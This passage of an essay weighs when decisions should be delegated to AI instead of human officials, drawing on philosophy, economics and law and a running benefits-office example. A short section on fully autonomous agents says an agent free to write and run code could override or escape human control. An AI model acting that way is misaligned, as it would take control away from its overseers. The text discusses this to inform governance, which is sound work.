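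The weights also affect how the office should set up the machine, because a model usually produces a probability and someone must choose the threshold at which the office acts on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice rather than an empirical one. In the earlier example of 100 identical claims, refusing them all means 30 wrongful refusals, and paying them all means 70 wrongful payments. Refusing is better only if a wrongful refusal is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, which the office cannot determine from its records.

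Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish prediction from judgment, in economic terms. They argue that AI reduces the cost of prediction, which is only one input into a decision. Deciding how much a wrongful refusal matters is a matter of judgment. The office's finance department might value one at the cost of handling an appeal, while a claimant facing eviction would value it far higher. Whoever sets the figure may determine whether the machine makes the decisions, and the rule does not specify who that should be.

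### Formal and real authority

To compare an official with a machine, the office has to know which of them is actually deciding. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their economic model, a human principal, such as a company director, employs a human agent who investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the agent, but if she knows little about the projects, she does best to approve his recommendation, because her own pick might be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

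Aghion and Tirole point out that overload produces the same result. A principal with too many decisions has no time to inform herself, so she approves many projects that she would have rejected if she had looked into them. An official who must approve each of a machine's recommendations is in a similar position if she has five minutes for each file. She has the right to reject any of them but seldom knows enough to do so. Approving them may even be sensible if the machine is usually right. But if her office counts these approvals as human decisions and compares their error rate with the machine's, both rates may largely reflect the machine's own recommendations.

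In the model, an agent with the formal right to decide works harder to learn about the projects, because nobody can overrule him, but the principal loses control over the choice. Delegating can also make a job more attractive to the agent, so Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a great deal to their agents. Neither benefit applies to software, which requires no incentive to work or to take the job. The case for delegating to a machine therefore has to rest on its cost and the quality of its decisions.

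Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts first and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. Suppose that reopening a housing claim costs the office 300. Correcting a mistake that costs 2,000 would be worthwhile, but correcting one that costs 100 would not. An office that lets the machine decide and checks afterwards may therefore leave small mistakes standing even when it finds them. If these figures count only the cost to the office, some of those mistakes may not be small for the claimant.

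### How a machine can weaken an official's effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model by letting an AI do the principal's investigating. In the benefits office, suppose that the machine works out the best way to settle a difficult claim with probability E. The official works out an answer with probability e, which increases with her effort. The best settlement is worth 1 to the office, and the one the official prefers is worth α. If nobody finds an answer, the office gains nothing. The office's expected gain is then:

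- *E + (1 − E)eα* if the machine has authority and the official fills the gaps
- *eα + (1 − e)E* if the official has authority and the machine fills the gaps

How hard the official works depends on who has authority. Her work matters under either arrangement if the machine has found nothing, but if the machine has found a settlement, her work matters only when she has authority, because she can then choose her own instead. Let β be the value to her of the machine's settlement, as a fraction of the value of the one she prefers. In an example with a simple effort cost, Athey and colleagues find that her effort e is 1 − E under the machine's authority and 1 − βE under her own. The machine reduces her effort in both cases, but more when it has authority. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

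The next table applies these formulas with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. This value of α means that the office and the official have nearly the same goals.

| Office's expected gain | Machine solves 50% of difficult claims | Machine solves 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Official decides, machine fills the gaps | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Machine decides, official fills the gaps | 0.73 | 0.95 |

A machine that solves half the difficult claims leaves the office worse off than it would be with no machine, because the official stops looking for answers she would otherwise have found. The machine should decide if it solves 95% of the claims. With these numbers, putting the machine in charge is better than having no machine only if it solves more than about 89%. The case for giving the machine authority is stronger when the official's aims differ from the office's. If E is at least as large as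 α, giving the machine authority is always best, because its answers are worth at least as much to the office as those of an official who solved every claim.

Athey and colleagues conclude that if staff effort depends strongly on the AI, an employer may do better with a less reliable AI than the best available, or even with one biased towards choices its staff dislike, so that they work harder to avoid them. They call these "unreliable" and "antagonistic" AI. They distinguish them from "replacement" AI, which takes over the decision, and "augmentation" AI, which helps a person who keeps it. This may make sense for a firm, but in a benefits office claimants would suffer from the errors of an AI that managers had deliberately left worse than it could be.

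These results are derived from assumptions, not observations of people at work, so they show that a better machine can lead to worse decisions but not how often it does. In the basic model, the machine either finds the best answer or reports nothing. An official can easily step in when the machine reports nothing, but she is less likely to notice a wrong answer stated with confidence. Athey and colleagues partly address this in an extension where the AI sometimes recommends the wrong project.

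The performance view still holds under the model if the office bases its calculation on the error rates it would have with the machine installed, including the effect of any loss of effort by officials. A test of the machine alone on old claims would miss that effect.

### Choosing the objective

Every comparison so far needs a standard of success, and people may disagree about what it should be. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, for example about violent crime in particular or about racial inequity. *From Arraignment to Resolution* criticises this line of research for reducing a case to a single prediction, such as whether the defendant will reoffend, when a case passes through a series of decisions that build on one another.

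Some decisions pose a more basic problem because there is no fact for the machine to predict. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts use models that predict a fact, the likelihood of reoffending, to judge what should happen to someone. The benefits office faces both kinds of question. It can check as a matter of fact whether savings exceed the limit, but whether a refusal would cause enough hardship to waive the limit is partly a judgment about what the town owes people. Two careful officials could disagree about that without either making an error, so the "5%" and "7%" in the calculation have no clear meaning for that decision.

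The office also can't judge decisions just by waiting to see how things turn out. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since outcomes also depend on luck. If an official waives the limit for a claimant who unexpectedly inherits money a month later, the waiver will look unnecessary, but it may have been right given what the official knew. The office could instead compare decisions against a list of correct ones, but compiling that list is often impractical.

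Defenders of the performance view can fairly reply that human officials need an objective too. If the office cannot say what counts as an error for a machine, it cannot claim that its officials make few errors. Officials already weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, but privately and perhaps differently from one another. Writing the weights down for a machine would at least let the town council argue about them.

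Sometimes the weights also matter less than they seem to. The bail simulation showed that crime could fall without more people in jail, or that fewer people could be jailed without more crime. Someone who cares about both can prefer either result to the judges' decisions without settling how many jail places one crime is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that every category of crime fell and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This is the most persuasive kind of evidence for the performance view, although it covers only the aims the researchers measured. None of the diagnostic formulas beat the doctors on both missed diagnoses and false alarms. Even without a result like the bail simulation's, people who disagree about the weights can sometimes agree on who should decide. In the earlier table, the official is the better choice whether a wrongful refusal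 costs 2,000 or 10,000.

### Errors that never reach the record

Even with an agreed objective, the office may lack the data to measure performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders likewise see repayments only from people whose loans they approved, so tests on those people misstate a lending algorithm's accuracy for all applicants. A related problem in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the distortion that arises when only patients selected for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis.

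In the benefits office, the missing outcomes would probably make refusals look better than they are. Later checks on paid claims reveal wrongful payments, but a wrongful refusal may come to light only if the claimant appeals. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten appeals, the machine's rate of wrongful refusals would appear to be 0.4% instead of 4%, and the official's 0.1% instead of 1%. With a wrongful refusal counted as 3,000 and a wrongful payment as 1,000, the machine's errors would appear to average 43 a claim and the official's 83. With all errors counted, the averages are 151 for the machine and 110 for the official. A machine trained on such records might also learn to refuse too readily, since most of its wrongful refusals would appear in the data as correct.

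Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and used the model to choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. They then compared crime among the defendants still free with crime among those the strict judge released. This method cannot show how defendants whom every judge jails would behave if released.

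Unrecorded information makes the comparison even harder. A judge may have released someone because of something she noticed in court, so the released and jailed defendants may differ in ways the data do not show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial results for this situation. Its more exact estimates assume that, among people whose records look alike, release was unrelated to how they would behave if released, and that every type of person had some chance of release.

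The benefits office has an easier remedy than the courts, because it can reopen a refused claim and check whether the claimant was eligible. Suppose it picks 500 refusals a year at random and spends 200 on a thorough review of each. The reviews would cost 100,000 in total, which is small compared with the 1.56 million that the machine saves, and the office would no longer depend on appeals to discover wrongful refusals. The reviews would work well for income and savings. For hardship, they would produce a second official's opinion, and the office could not call either opinion an error until someone defined hardship.

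## The view that some decisions must stay with a person

Suppose the benefits office solves its measurement problems and finds that the machine makes fewer mistakes than its officials on every type of claim. On the performance view, the machine should then decide every claim. Many people would still object to a machine deciding certain matters, no matter how accurate it became.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes this position in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It accepts that people may rely on AI for efficacy, but says that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also calls for a person to make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. This would apply to firing a weapon at someone but not to issuing a parking fine. It is less clear whether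 it applies to refusing a housing allowance, because the office can reverse the refusal in a day but the claimant may already have lost her flat.

How far a rule reserving decisions for people should extend depends on the reason for it. The main arguments for such a rule give different reasons and cover different decisions. Some would allow an AI system to decide first, as long as a person reviews the decision.

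### Matters a person should decide for herself

*The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) sets two conditions for one party to have legitimate authority over another. An authority meets the first, the normal justification thesis, if people who obey it do better at following the reasons that already apply to them than they would by relying on their own judgment. For example, a patient with weak kidneys has good reason to take a safe dose of a drug, and she will probably get closer to that dose by following her pharmacist's instructions than by working it out herself. If a program calculates doses better than the pharmacist, the thesis favours following the program.

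*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's account of authority to AI in government. It distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A program that estimates a 70% chance that a claim is ineligible has at most theoretical authority. If a government office takes the program's output as the ruling, it is treating the program as a practical authority.

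Raz also holds that an authority's directive should replace the subject's own weighing of the reasons behind it. Someone who reconsiders each directive and obeys only when she agrees loses the benefit of the authority's better judgment. This counts against having officials decide each claim again after a more accurate machine has decided it.

The second condition, the independence condition, limits the first. It requires that getting the answer right be more important than deciding for oneself. A matching program might pick happier marriages than people pick for themselves, but most people would think it more important to choose their own spouse, even if the program became more accurate. The same may be true of choosing a career, a religion or some medical treatments.

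The condition gives the housing claimant little help, because she does not decide her own claim either way, whether an official rules on it or a program does. The same is true of a defendant awaiting sentence and a driver contesting a fine. Where the condition does apply, the person concerned must make the decision, and other people have no more authority over it than a machine has.

Two objections to Raz's account bear on public offices. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for democratic authorities. One might think that a town's rules bind its residents partly because the residents had an equal say in them, even if a wiser body could have written better ones. Placani (2021) points out that Raz's account depends on people being able to know that an authority is legitimate, and she doubts that they can. A claimant who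 cannot see the machine's error rates cannot tell whether she has reason to accept its rulings. The office could help by publishing its audits, though she would then have to trust them.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality, because they expect the common defence, that humans catch mistakes machines miss, to weaken as machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind, which they call role-reversibility. Unlike a machine, a judge who sentences someone for drunk driving could one day face the same charge. Judgment by someone in that position is a form of self-rule, because the community applies its law to its own members.

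Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the public and return to it. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also tries robots as defendants.

The idea fits criminal trials better than most other decisions. A council employee who issues parking fines probably parks a car too, so the roles are reversible, but few drivers would feel wronged because a camera had issued the fine. Reversibility presumably matters more in court because the outcome is more severe. A benefits official could lose her job and need the allowance, though one with a secure post and a paid-off house is unlikely to. In war, a soldier who fires on an enemy is usually open to attack herself, while someone operating a drone from another continent is much less exposed. The principle would therefore count against some human decisions as well.

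Human review might satisfy the principle if the reviewer judged the whole case again and could overturn the machine's verdict. Checking that the software had run correctly would not be enough, because the reviewer would be judging the software instead of the defendant.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves ends that AI judges might achieve without it. For example, a human judge who is subject to the law has a personal reason not to make it crueller than she could bear. A program has no such reason, but legislators who are subject to its rulings could limit what it may impose. Role-reversibility could then be necessary only for human judges.

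This works only if the value of role-reversibility lies in its effects. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) deny this in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They call role-reversibility a deontic reason, one that holds even if machines produce better results in every way. The disagreement is then about whether it matters in itself that equals judge one another, which no test of an AI judge could settle.

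Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it. A program could shorten one prison sentence in ten at random, or shorten every first offender's sentence, but neither would be mercy, because the first is a lottery and the second is a rule. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, answers that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one from somebody who can grant it. Huq also observes that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has imposed its decision. If so, mercy requires human review, but machines could still make the first decision.

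### Reasons and dignity

Two courts could give two defendants the same sentence and still treat them differently. In one, a judge hears the defendant's excuse and explains why she rejects it. In the other, a program prints the sentence with a list of the factors that influenced it most. Even if the list is accurate, nobody has considered the defendant's excuse.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) argues that the debate about replacing judges with AI focuses too much on whether decisions conform to the law. He thinks the process matters too, including its explainability, answerability and reciprocity. Roughly, the defendant should be able to learn the reasons for the decision, someone should have to answer for those reasons, and judge and defendant should face each other as people subject to the same law. Tasioulas does not conclude that AI may never replace a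 judge. Losing these features is a drawback that a driver might gladly accept if a machine cancels a mistaken parking fine within minutes, but it is far more serious when the decision is a prison sentence.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related argument that mixes two claims. The first is that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. This is a claim about performance, and better machines could prove it wrong. The second is that relying heavily on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. If the benefits office replaces "hardship" with a ratio of rent to income, the machine may calculate the ratio perfectly, but the office is no longer judging hardship, which the law requires it to do.

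Huq is sceptical of appeals to dignity. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. He also disputes that a human decision is always more dignified. In a mass system such as welfare, an official may sum up a claimant in a few minutes, and the claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. Some claimants would rather give their bank statements to a machine. This argument is plausible, but other claimants will want a person to hear them, so it supports giving each claimant the choice more than automating the decision for everyone.

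Huq also doubts that human decisions are easier to understand. Nobody can inspect a judge's thinking, and court procedure already confuses many defendants. This weakens the argument from explainability but has little effect on the argument from answerability. A defendant's lawyer can question a judge's stated reasons on appeal and quote them in the next case. A program could also produce a fluent explanation, but it would bind nobody unless an official agreed to take responsibility for it. Having an official review the program's decision would be enough, provided she considered the case and gave her own reasons.

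*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a middle position. Rules drawn from data suit most of the people they cover, but some people are exceptions, such as the claimant with the fire insurance payment. Whether a rule respects a person's right to be an exception depends on how far it considers the individual, how uncertain its conclusion is, and how much harm a mistake would do. A prison sentence would therefore need much more individual attention than a parking fine. A machine could in principle meet this standard, so someone can accept that people should be treated as individuals without requiring a human decision.

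### Who answers for the harm

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a case in which it is hard to say who is responsible for an injury. A care home introduces robots that help its residents stand up. The developers have worked with physical therapists, and the manager has years of experience with such technology. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

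People are normally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and some knowledge of what might happen. The philosophers Andreas Matthias, in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, in 2007, argued that when an autonomous machine causes harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. If someone must always answer for certain acts, people should not delegate those acts to such machines. Sparrow wrote about autonomous weapons, but the argument extends naturally to sentencing, where the state deliberately harms somebody. It is weak for parking fines, because a council can refund a mistaken fine and apologise without finding someone to blame.

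A reviewer could close the gap if she understood the case well enough to have real control over the outcome. If she approved the machine's ruling without that understanding, she would lack that control too, and her signature would only hide the gap.

Porter replies that responsibility traces back to the people who chose to delegate, even if they later lacked control and knowledge. Several people usually share that choice. Some delegate "on the ground", as the care home manager did, while others design, constrain and approve the system earlier. Porter distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The harm to Tom is attributable to all of these people, so it is fair to ask them to account for it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk.

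On this account, some people may have to answer to Tom even though nobody is to blame. That could look like the gap renamed, but the same thing happens when a careful surgeon's patient reacts unpredictably to an anaesthetic, and people do not usually conclude that surgeons should stop operating. The reply is harder to accept when applied to low-ranking staff. An official who starts the benefits software each morning is delegating in practice, but her managers may have ordered her to use it. It seems fairer to trace responsibility to the managers, who could have refused to buy the software.

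If Porter is right, keeping a person responsible requires identifiable people to have set the level of delegation carefully and for good reasons, but nobody has to decide or review individual claims. A town that cannot say who approved its software, or why, does not meet that requirement, even if an official signs every letter.

### Rule by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people are governed. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that legitimate public decision-making must not only produce good results but also let people take part in it and understand it. He worries that both become harder as authorities rely on systems that are secret or too complex for most people to follow.

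Unlike the others, this worry is about the combined effect of many automated decisions, whatever their type. One automatic parking fine does not threaten self-government, but a town might automate its fines, school places, housing and policing one at a time, with a good case for each, until residents could no longer follow or influence how the town treats them. Adding a human reviewer to each decision would help little, because a reviewer can correct a single fine without making the system easier to understand. Residents would need a say in the rules and a way to examine how the systems apply them.

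Participation can also make decisions worse. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave way to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Households with undetected bad pipes suffered from that choice whether or not they had joined in the pressure, which weakens the argument that residents were entitled to choose a worse method for their own streets. Danaher himself considered both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and was not confident that either would work.

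### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, focus on how AI systems are designed. They rank systems into levels by how much the AI model controls, and they want developers not to build fully autonomous agents, whatever decisions people might give them. The last column of the table applies their levels to the benefits office.

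| What the model does | Who is in control | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect on what the program does next | The person | It summarises a lease |
| Chooses between fixed paths | The person sets how each step works; the system decides when it runs | It sends each file to "pay" or "refuse" |
| Chooses a tool and how to use it | The person sets what the program does; the system decides how | It picks a database and searches for the claimant's income |
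| Decides which steps to take and when to stop | The person sets which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how | It investigates a claim until it has enough evidence |
| Writes and runs new code | The system | It writes its own program to clear the backlog |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and sorted the benefits and risks they found by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control. A model's mistake might lead a simple system to choose the wrong tool. In an agent that takes many steps, one mistake can lead to others, and an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. Mitchell and colleagues expect a better balance of risk and benefit from semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also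 argues against full autonomy.

This is mainly an argument about danger, so it is closer to the performance view than to role-reversibility. If engineers could prove that an agent would stay within safe limits, much of the case against building it would disappear. Mitchell and colleagues classify risks but don't measure them, and they find that some benefits grow with autonomy too. Their conclusion is most persuasive for severe, irreversible harms, where even a small chance of losing control might outweigh saving a lot of effort.

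The paper also gives two definitions of full autonomy. Its table includes any model that writes and runs new code. Its text describes systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent that writes code on a sealed computer with no access to payments. The narrower definition is easier to defend because the danger comes from escaping human limits, and writing code is only one way to do that.

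Neither version protects the housing claimant. Software that refuses thousands of claims without any official reading them could belong in the second row of the table, since it only chooses between paths that people have fixed. A weapon that fires whenever a fixed program recognises a target might belong there too. A ban on fully autonomous agents would prevent some dangerous designs, but it would not settle which decisions the permitted machines may make.

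### Huq's alternative to a right to a human decision

Huq considers whether people should have a general right to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or uses coercion against them. European data protection law already contains a version of this right. Huq first asks what the right could mean, since every machine decision already involves people who choose the model's design, select its training data, label examples and maintain the system. He concludes that the right is meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the particular person. In practice, this means a human review or removing the machine from the case.

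The most sympathetic example he discusses comes from Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have access to such a person.

Huq replies that a right has to work across everyone who uses it. Reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, and the people who appeal may be those with the most money or confidence rather than the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who successfully challenge low grades that their children deserved.

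For example, suppose the machine refuses 1,000 housing claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the people it wrongly refused, 60 appeal, and so do 240 of the other 900. The official who hears the appeals grants 80% of the justified ones and 25% of the unjustified ones. She corrects 48 errors and makes 60 new ones, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 112.

After the appeals, however, only 52 of the errors are wrongful refusals, and the other 60 are wrongful payments. With the earlier weights of 3,000 for a wrongful refusal and 1,000 for a wrongful payment, the loss falls from 300,000 to 216,000, so the appeals are worth having unless hearing them costs more than 84,000. Huq recognises that overturning a correct decision does harm, which in bail cases may include a violent crime. A right of appeal might therefore do more harm than good in bail cases and still be worth having in housing.

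Huq supports his argument with studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. His other main example, federal sentencing, is less convincing. Starting in 2005, the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This inconsistency does not show that sentences became less accurate, because no independent record exists of the sentence each person deserved. Huq himself accepts that a disparity alone does not prove that a system is flawed.

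Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He wants the law to encourage "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the claims it scores as 30% likely to be ineligible are ineligible. The right Huq proposes also includes due process, privacy and equality. Claimants could challenge a system that relied on bad records or worked worse for one group than another, and a successful challenge would improve the decisions for everyone.

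This would suit parking fines and routine income checks, where there are many cases and the facts are easy to verify. It would help someone like Taylor less, because even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes, and a lawsuit that improves the background check two years later will not get her housing this month. She needs someone, or possibly another program, to correct her record now. Huq's evidence against human overrides mostly concerns predictions about offenders, and it is of little use in judging whether a clerk can notice that a file describes the wrong woman.

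Huq comes closer to his opponents when he rules out machines for decisions that have no measurable outcome to predict, or that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". A machine might therefore estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend, but it should not decide how much punishment he deserves. In the benefits office, officials would still decide on the hardship waiver. Tasioulas could accept the same division of work for a different reason, which is that somebody owes the claimant an answer. The two reasons could lead to different responses if a claimant disputes the savings figure and wants a person to explain it. Huq would ask whether the system is reliable, and the claimant might still feel that nobody had listened to her.

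## Rival answers to who should set the level

Under the performance view, somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is, and if some decisions are to be reserved for people, somebody has to decide which ones. In the benefits office, that could be the claimant, the official, the managers, the software company or the legislature. Each knows or risks something the others do not, and most also have some reason to choose badly.

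### The claimant and the official

The claimant has the most at stake, since she may lose the flat if she is wrongly refused. Letting claimants choose would also suit both those who prefer a machine and those who want a person to hear them.

Letting a claimant choose between a machine and an official does little for her if she lacks information or a real alternative. She doesn't know how often either gets claims wrong, and if she applies only once in her life, she can't learn from experience. If the machine answers in two days and an official in ten weeks, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday will pick the machine whatever she thinks of it. She can't take her claim to a rival office, as a bank customer could switch banks. Even good information wouldn't guarantee a good choice, because a claimant who was hiding savings from the office would pick whichever decider was easier to fool.

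The official knows the individual case. Feng and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent read and summarise reports but keeps the data analysis for herself, because she knows what the agent does well. An official could likewise let an agent settle a claim from a tenant with one employer, then take over the next file because the lease looks odd. Nobody could write a rule in advance that fitted the cases so closely.

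The same freedom lets her delegate for her own convenience. Late on a Friday, with 30 files left, she may hand over the hardship claims that take longest, though the claimants, not she, could lose their homes if the machine gets them wrong. Or she may fear for her job and keep routine claims that the machine would settle faster. Two officials in the same office could also set different levels, so a claimant's treatment would depend on which official handled the claim.

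### The office and the software company

The managers see all the claims together. They know the backlog, the budget and what their staff can do, and they can compare results before and after a change. They are also easy to hold to account, since a court can order the office to explain its decisions and voters can replace the council that runs it.

There is some evidence that the right level depends on local circumstances. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a well-known management game in which companies along a supply chain order beer from one another. Overall, an agent's autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs, but more autonomy helped the companies nearer the source of the beer and harmed those nearer the customer. A developer that set one level for the whole chain would have got it wrong for some companies.

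The managers' weakness is that they gain from lower costs while other people suffer most of the errors. The earlier machine, which makes more wrongful refusals than an official but fewer wrongful payments, is an example. Over 40,000 claims, it saves the office 1.56 million in processing and 400,000 in wrongful payments, but wrongly refuses an extra 1,200 people, or 3% of claimants. If one in ten of them appeals and each appeal costs the office 300, the office pays 36,000. If each wrongful refusal costs the claimant 3,000, the 1,200 claimants lose 3.6 million between them. Managers who looked only at their own budget would install the machine, even though claimants lose more than the office saves.

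The developer usually knows the most about how the system fails. It may have tested the software on claims from dozens of towns, and it knows which kinds of lease cause errors. It also sets the defaults. But the developer may be able to charge more for software that works alone, and if it warns frankly about hardship claims, it could lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't. A developer worried about lawsuits might instead forbid a use that would help claimants.

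Under the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, an outside body would cap the level at which a developer's agent can operate. Other developers and agents could also use the certificate to learn how the agent behaves. For example, if the office's agent asks a landlord's agent to confirm the rent, a certificate could show whether a person checks the answers.

An independent certifier would not profit from selling the software, but its certificates might soon be out of date. Trumpler and colleagues object that sorting agents into fixed levels depends on the assessor's judgement and cannot track an agent's autonomy over its lifetime. They also distinguish between the decisions an agent may make (its authority) and how independently it makes them in practice (its autonomy). An agent certified to act only with an official's approval might still run unchecked if officials approve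 everything. A certificate that caps the level would also leave the office's managers to choose among the levels below the cap.

### Legislatures and public participation

A legislature can consider people the office and the claimant have no reason to think about, such as taxpayers, landlords and families further down the waiting list. It can also set a minimum of human involvement that no office may undercut to save money. Its main weakness is slowness, since software can change several times while a bill is in committee. It must also write one rule for hundreds of offices whose claims its members have never seen, and most of the people who elect it may never need a housing allowance.

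AI4People, the project that produced the principle of autonomy, suggested involving the public more directly. The second of its twenty recommendations is to assess which tasks and decisions should not be delegated to AI systems, using "participatory mechanisms" so that the result fits society's values and public opinion. The assessment should also consider existing law and draw on continuing dialogue between government, industry and civil society. Before buying any software, a town might follow this recommendation by asking thirty residents, including some claimants, to spend two weekends on the question.

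That would give claimants a say early enough to affect the decision. But the recommendation does not specify who picks the participants or whether anyone has to follow their conclusions. If the managers can buy the software despite the residents' objections, they still set the level.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes this approach in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), which makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that it makes people overlook moral problems and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic.

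Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy is weak in the benefits office, where the state exercises power over someone who needs its money. His objection about resources is much more serious there. A claimant with two jobs and small children has little time for weekend meetings, whereas a software company can send paid staff to every one. The town also already has an elected council that could vote on the purchase. Paying claimants to advise the council would meet some of his concerns and keep most of what AI4People proposed.

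### Delegating to allies and experts

Legislatures face a similar choice when they decide how much power to give government agencies. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare it with a firm's decision to make a part or buy it. The US Congress can write detailed rules itself, which takes time and expertise, or leave the details to an agency that may have other aims. Epstein and O'Halloran studied major laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, and more on technical subjects, where the executive knew more than Congress did.

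A simple model illustrates how the two considerations trade off. Suppose the town council wants each hardship payment to match the family's need, and its loss is the square of the error. If it pays every family the average need, its average loss is *s²*, where *s* is the standard deviation of need across families. An official knows each family's need but always pays *b* too little, to protect the budget, so the loss under her is *b²*. The council should therefore delegate when *b²* is less than *s²*. With *s* = 100 and *b* = 60, the average loss is 10,000 under the fixed payment and 3,600 under the official, so the council should let her decide even though she underpays.

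Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz examined models of this kind in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004). Few of the results depended on the principal's dislike of risk, but many depended on the assumption that the principal is equally uncertain about every policy it might choose. That assumption would fail for a town council that has made the same payment for years and knows its effects well. Such a council needs an expert less as long as it keeps to the familiar amount.

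The calculation also assumes that the council knows *b*. An AI system's goals are harder to establish than an official's, because its developers may not know exactly what it learned in training. Suppose the machine is equally likely to overpay or underpay everyone by 150. Its average bias is zero, but the expected loss is 22,500, and the council would do better with the fixed payment. Uncertainty about an agent's goals is therefore a reason against delegating, just as a known difference in goals is.

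Much of this doubt would remain for rare cases even after tests on old claims, but the council could limit the damage. Epstein and O'Halloran describe how Congress attaches spending limits, time limits, reporting duties and appeals procedures to the powers it delegates. The council could likewise cap how far the machine may depart from the usual payment, and make its permission expire after a year unless renewed.

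All of this advice is for whoever is already in charge. A machine that shared the managers' goals perfectly might still serve claimants poorly. The theory is more useful for deciding who should set the level if citizens are the principal and the candidates are their possible agents. Elected legislators are more likely to share the citizens' goals, while developers know more about the systems. A 2026 dispute between a developer and an elected government was about these two qualifications.

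### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began supplying a version called Claude Gov to US national security users in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts of what followed. The terms of use let the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, use Claude for tasks such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

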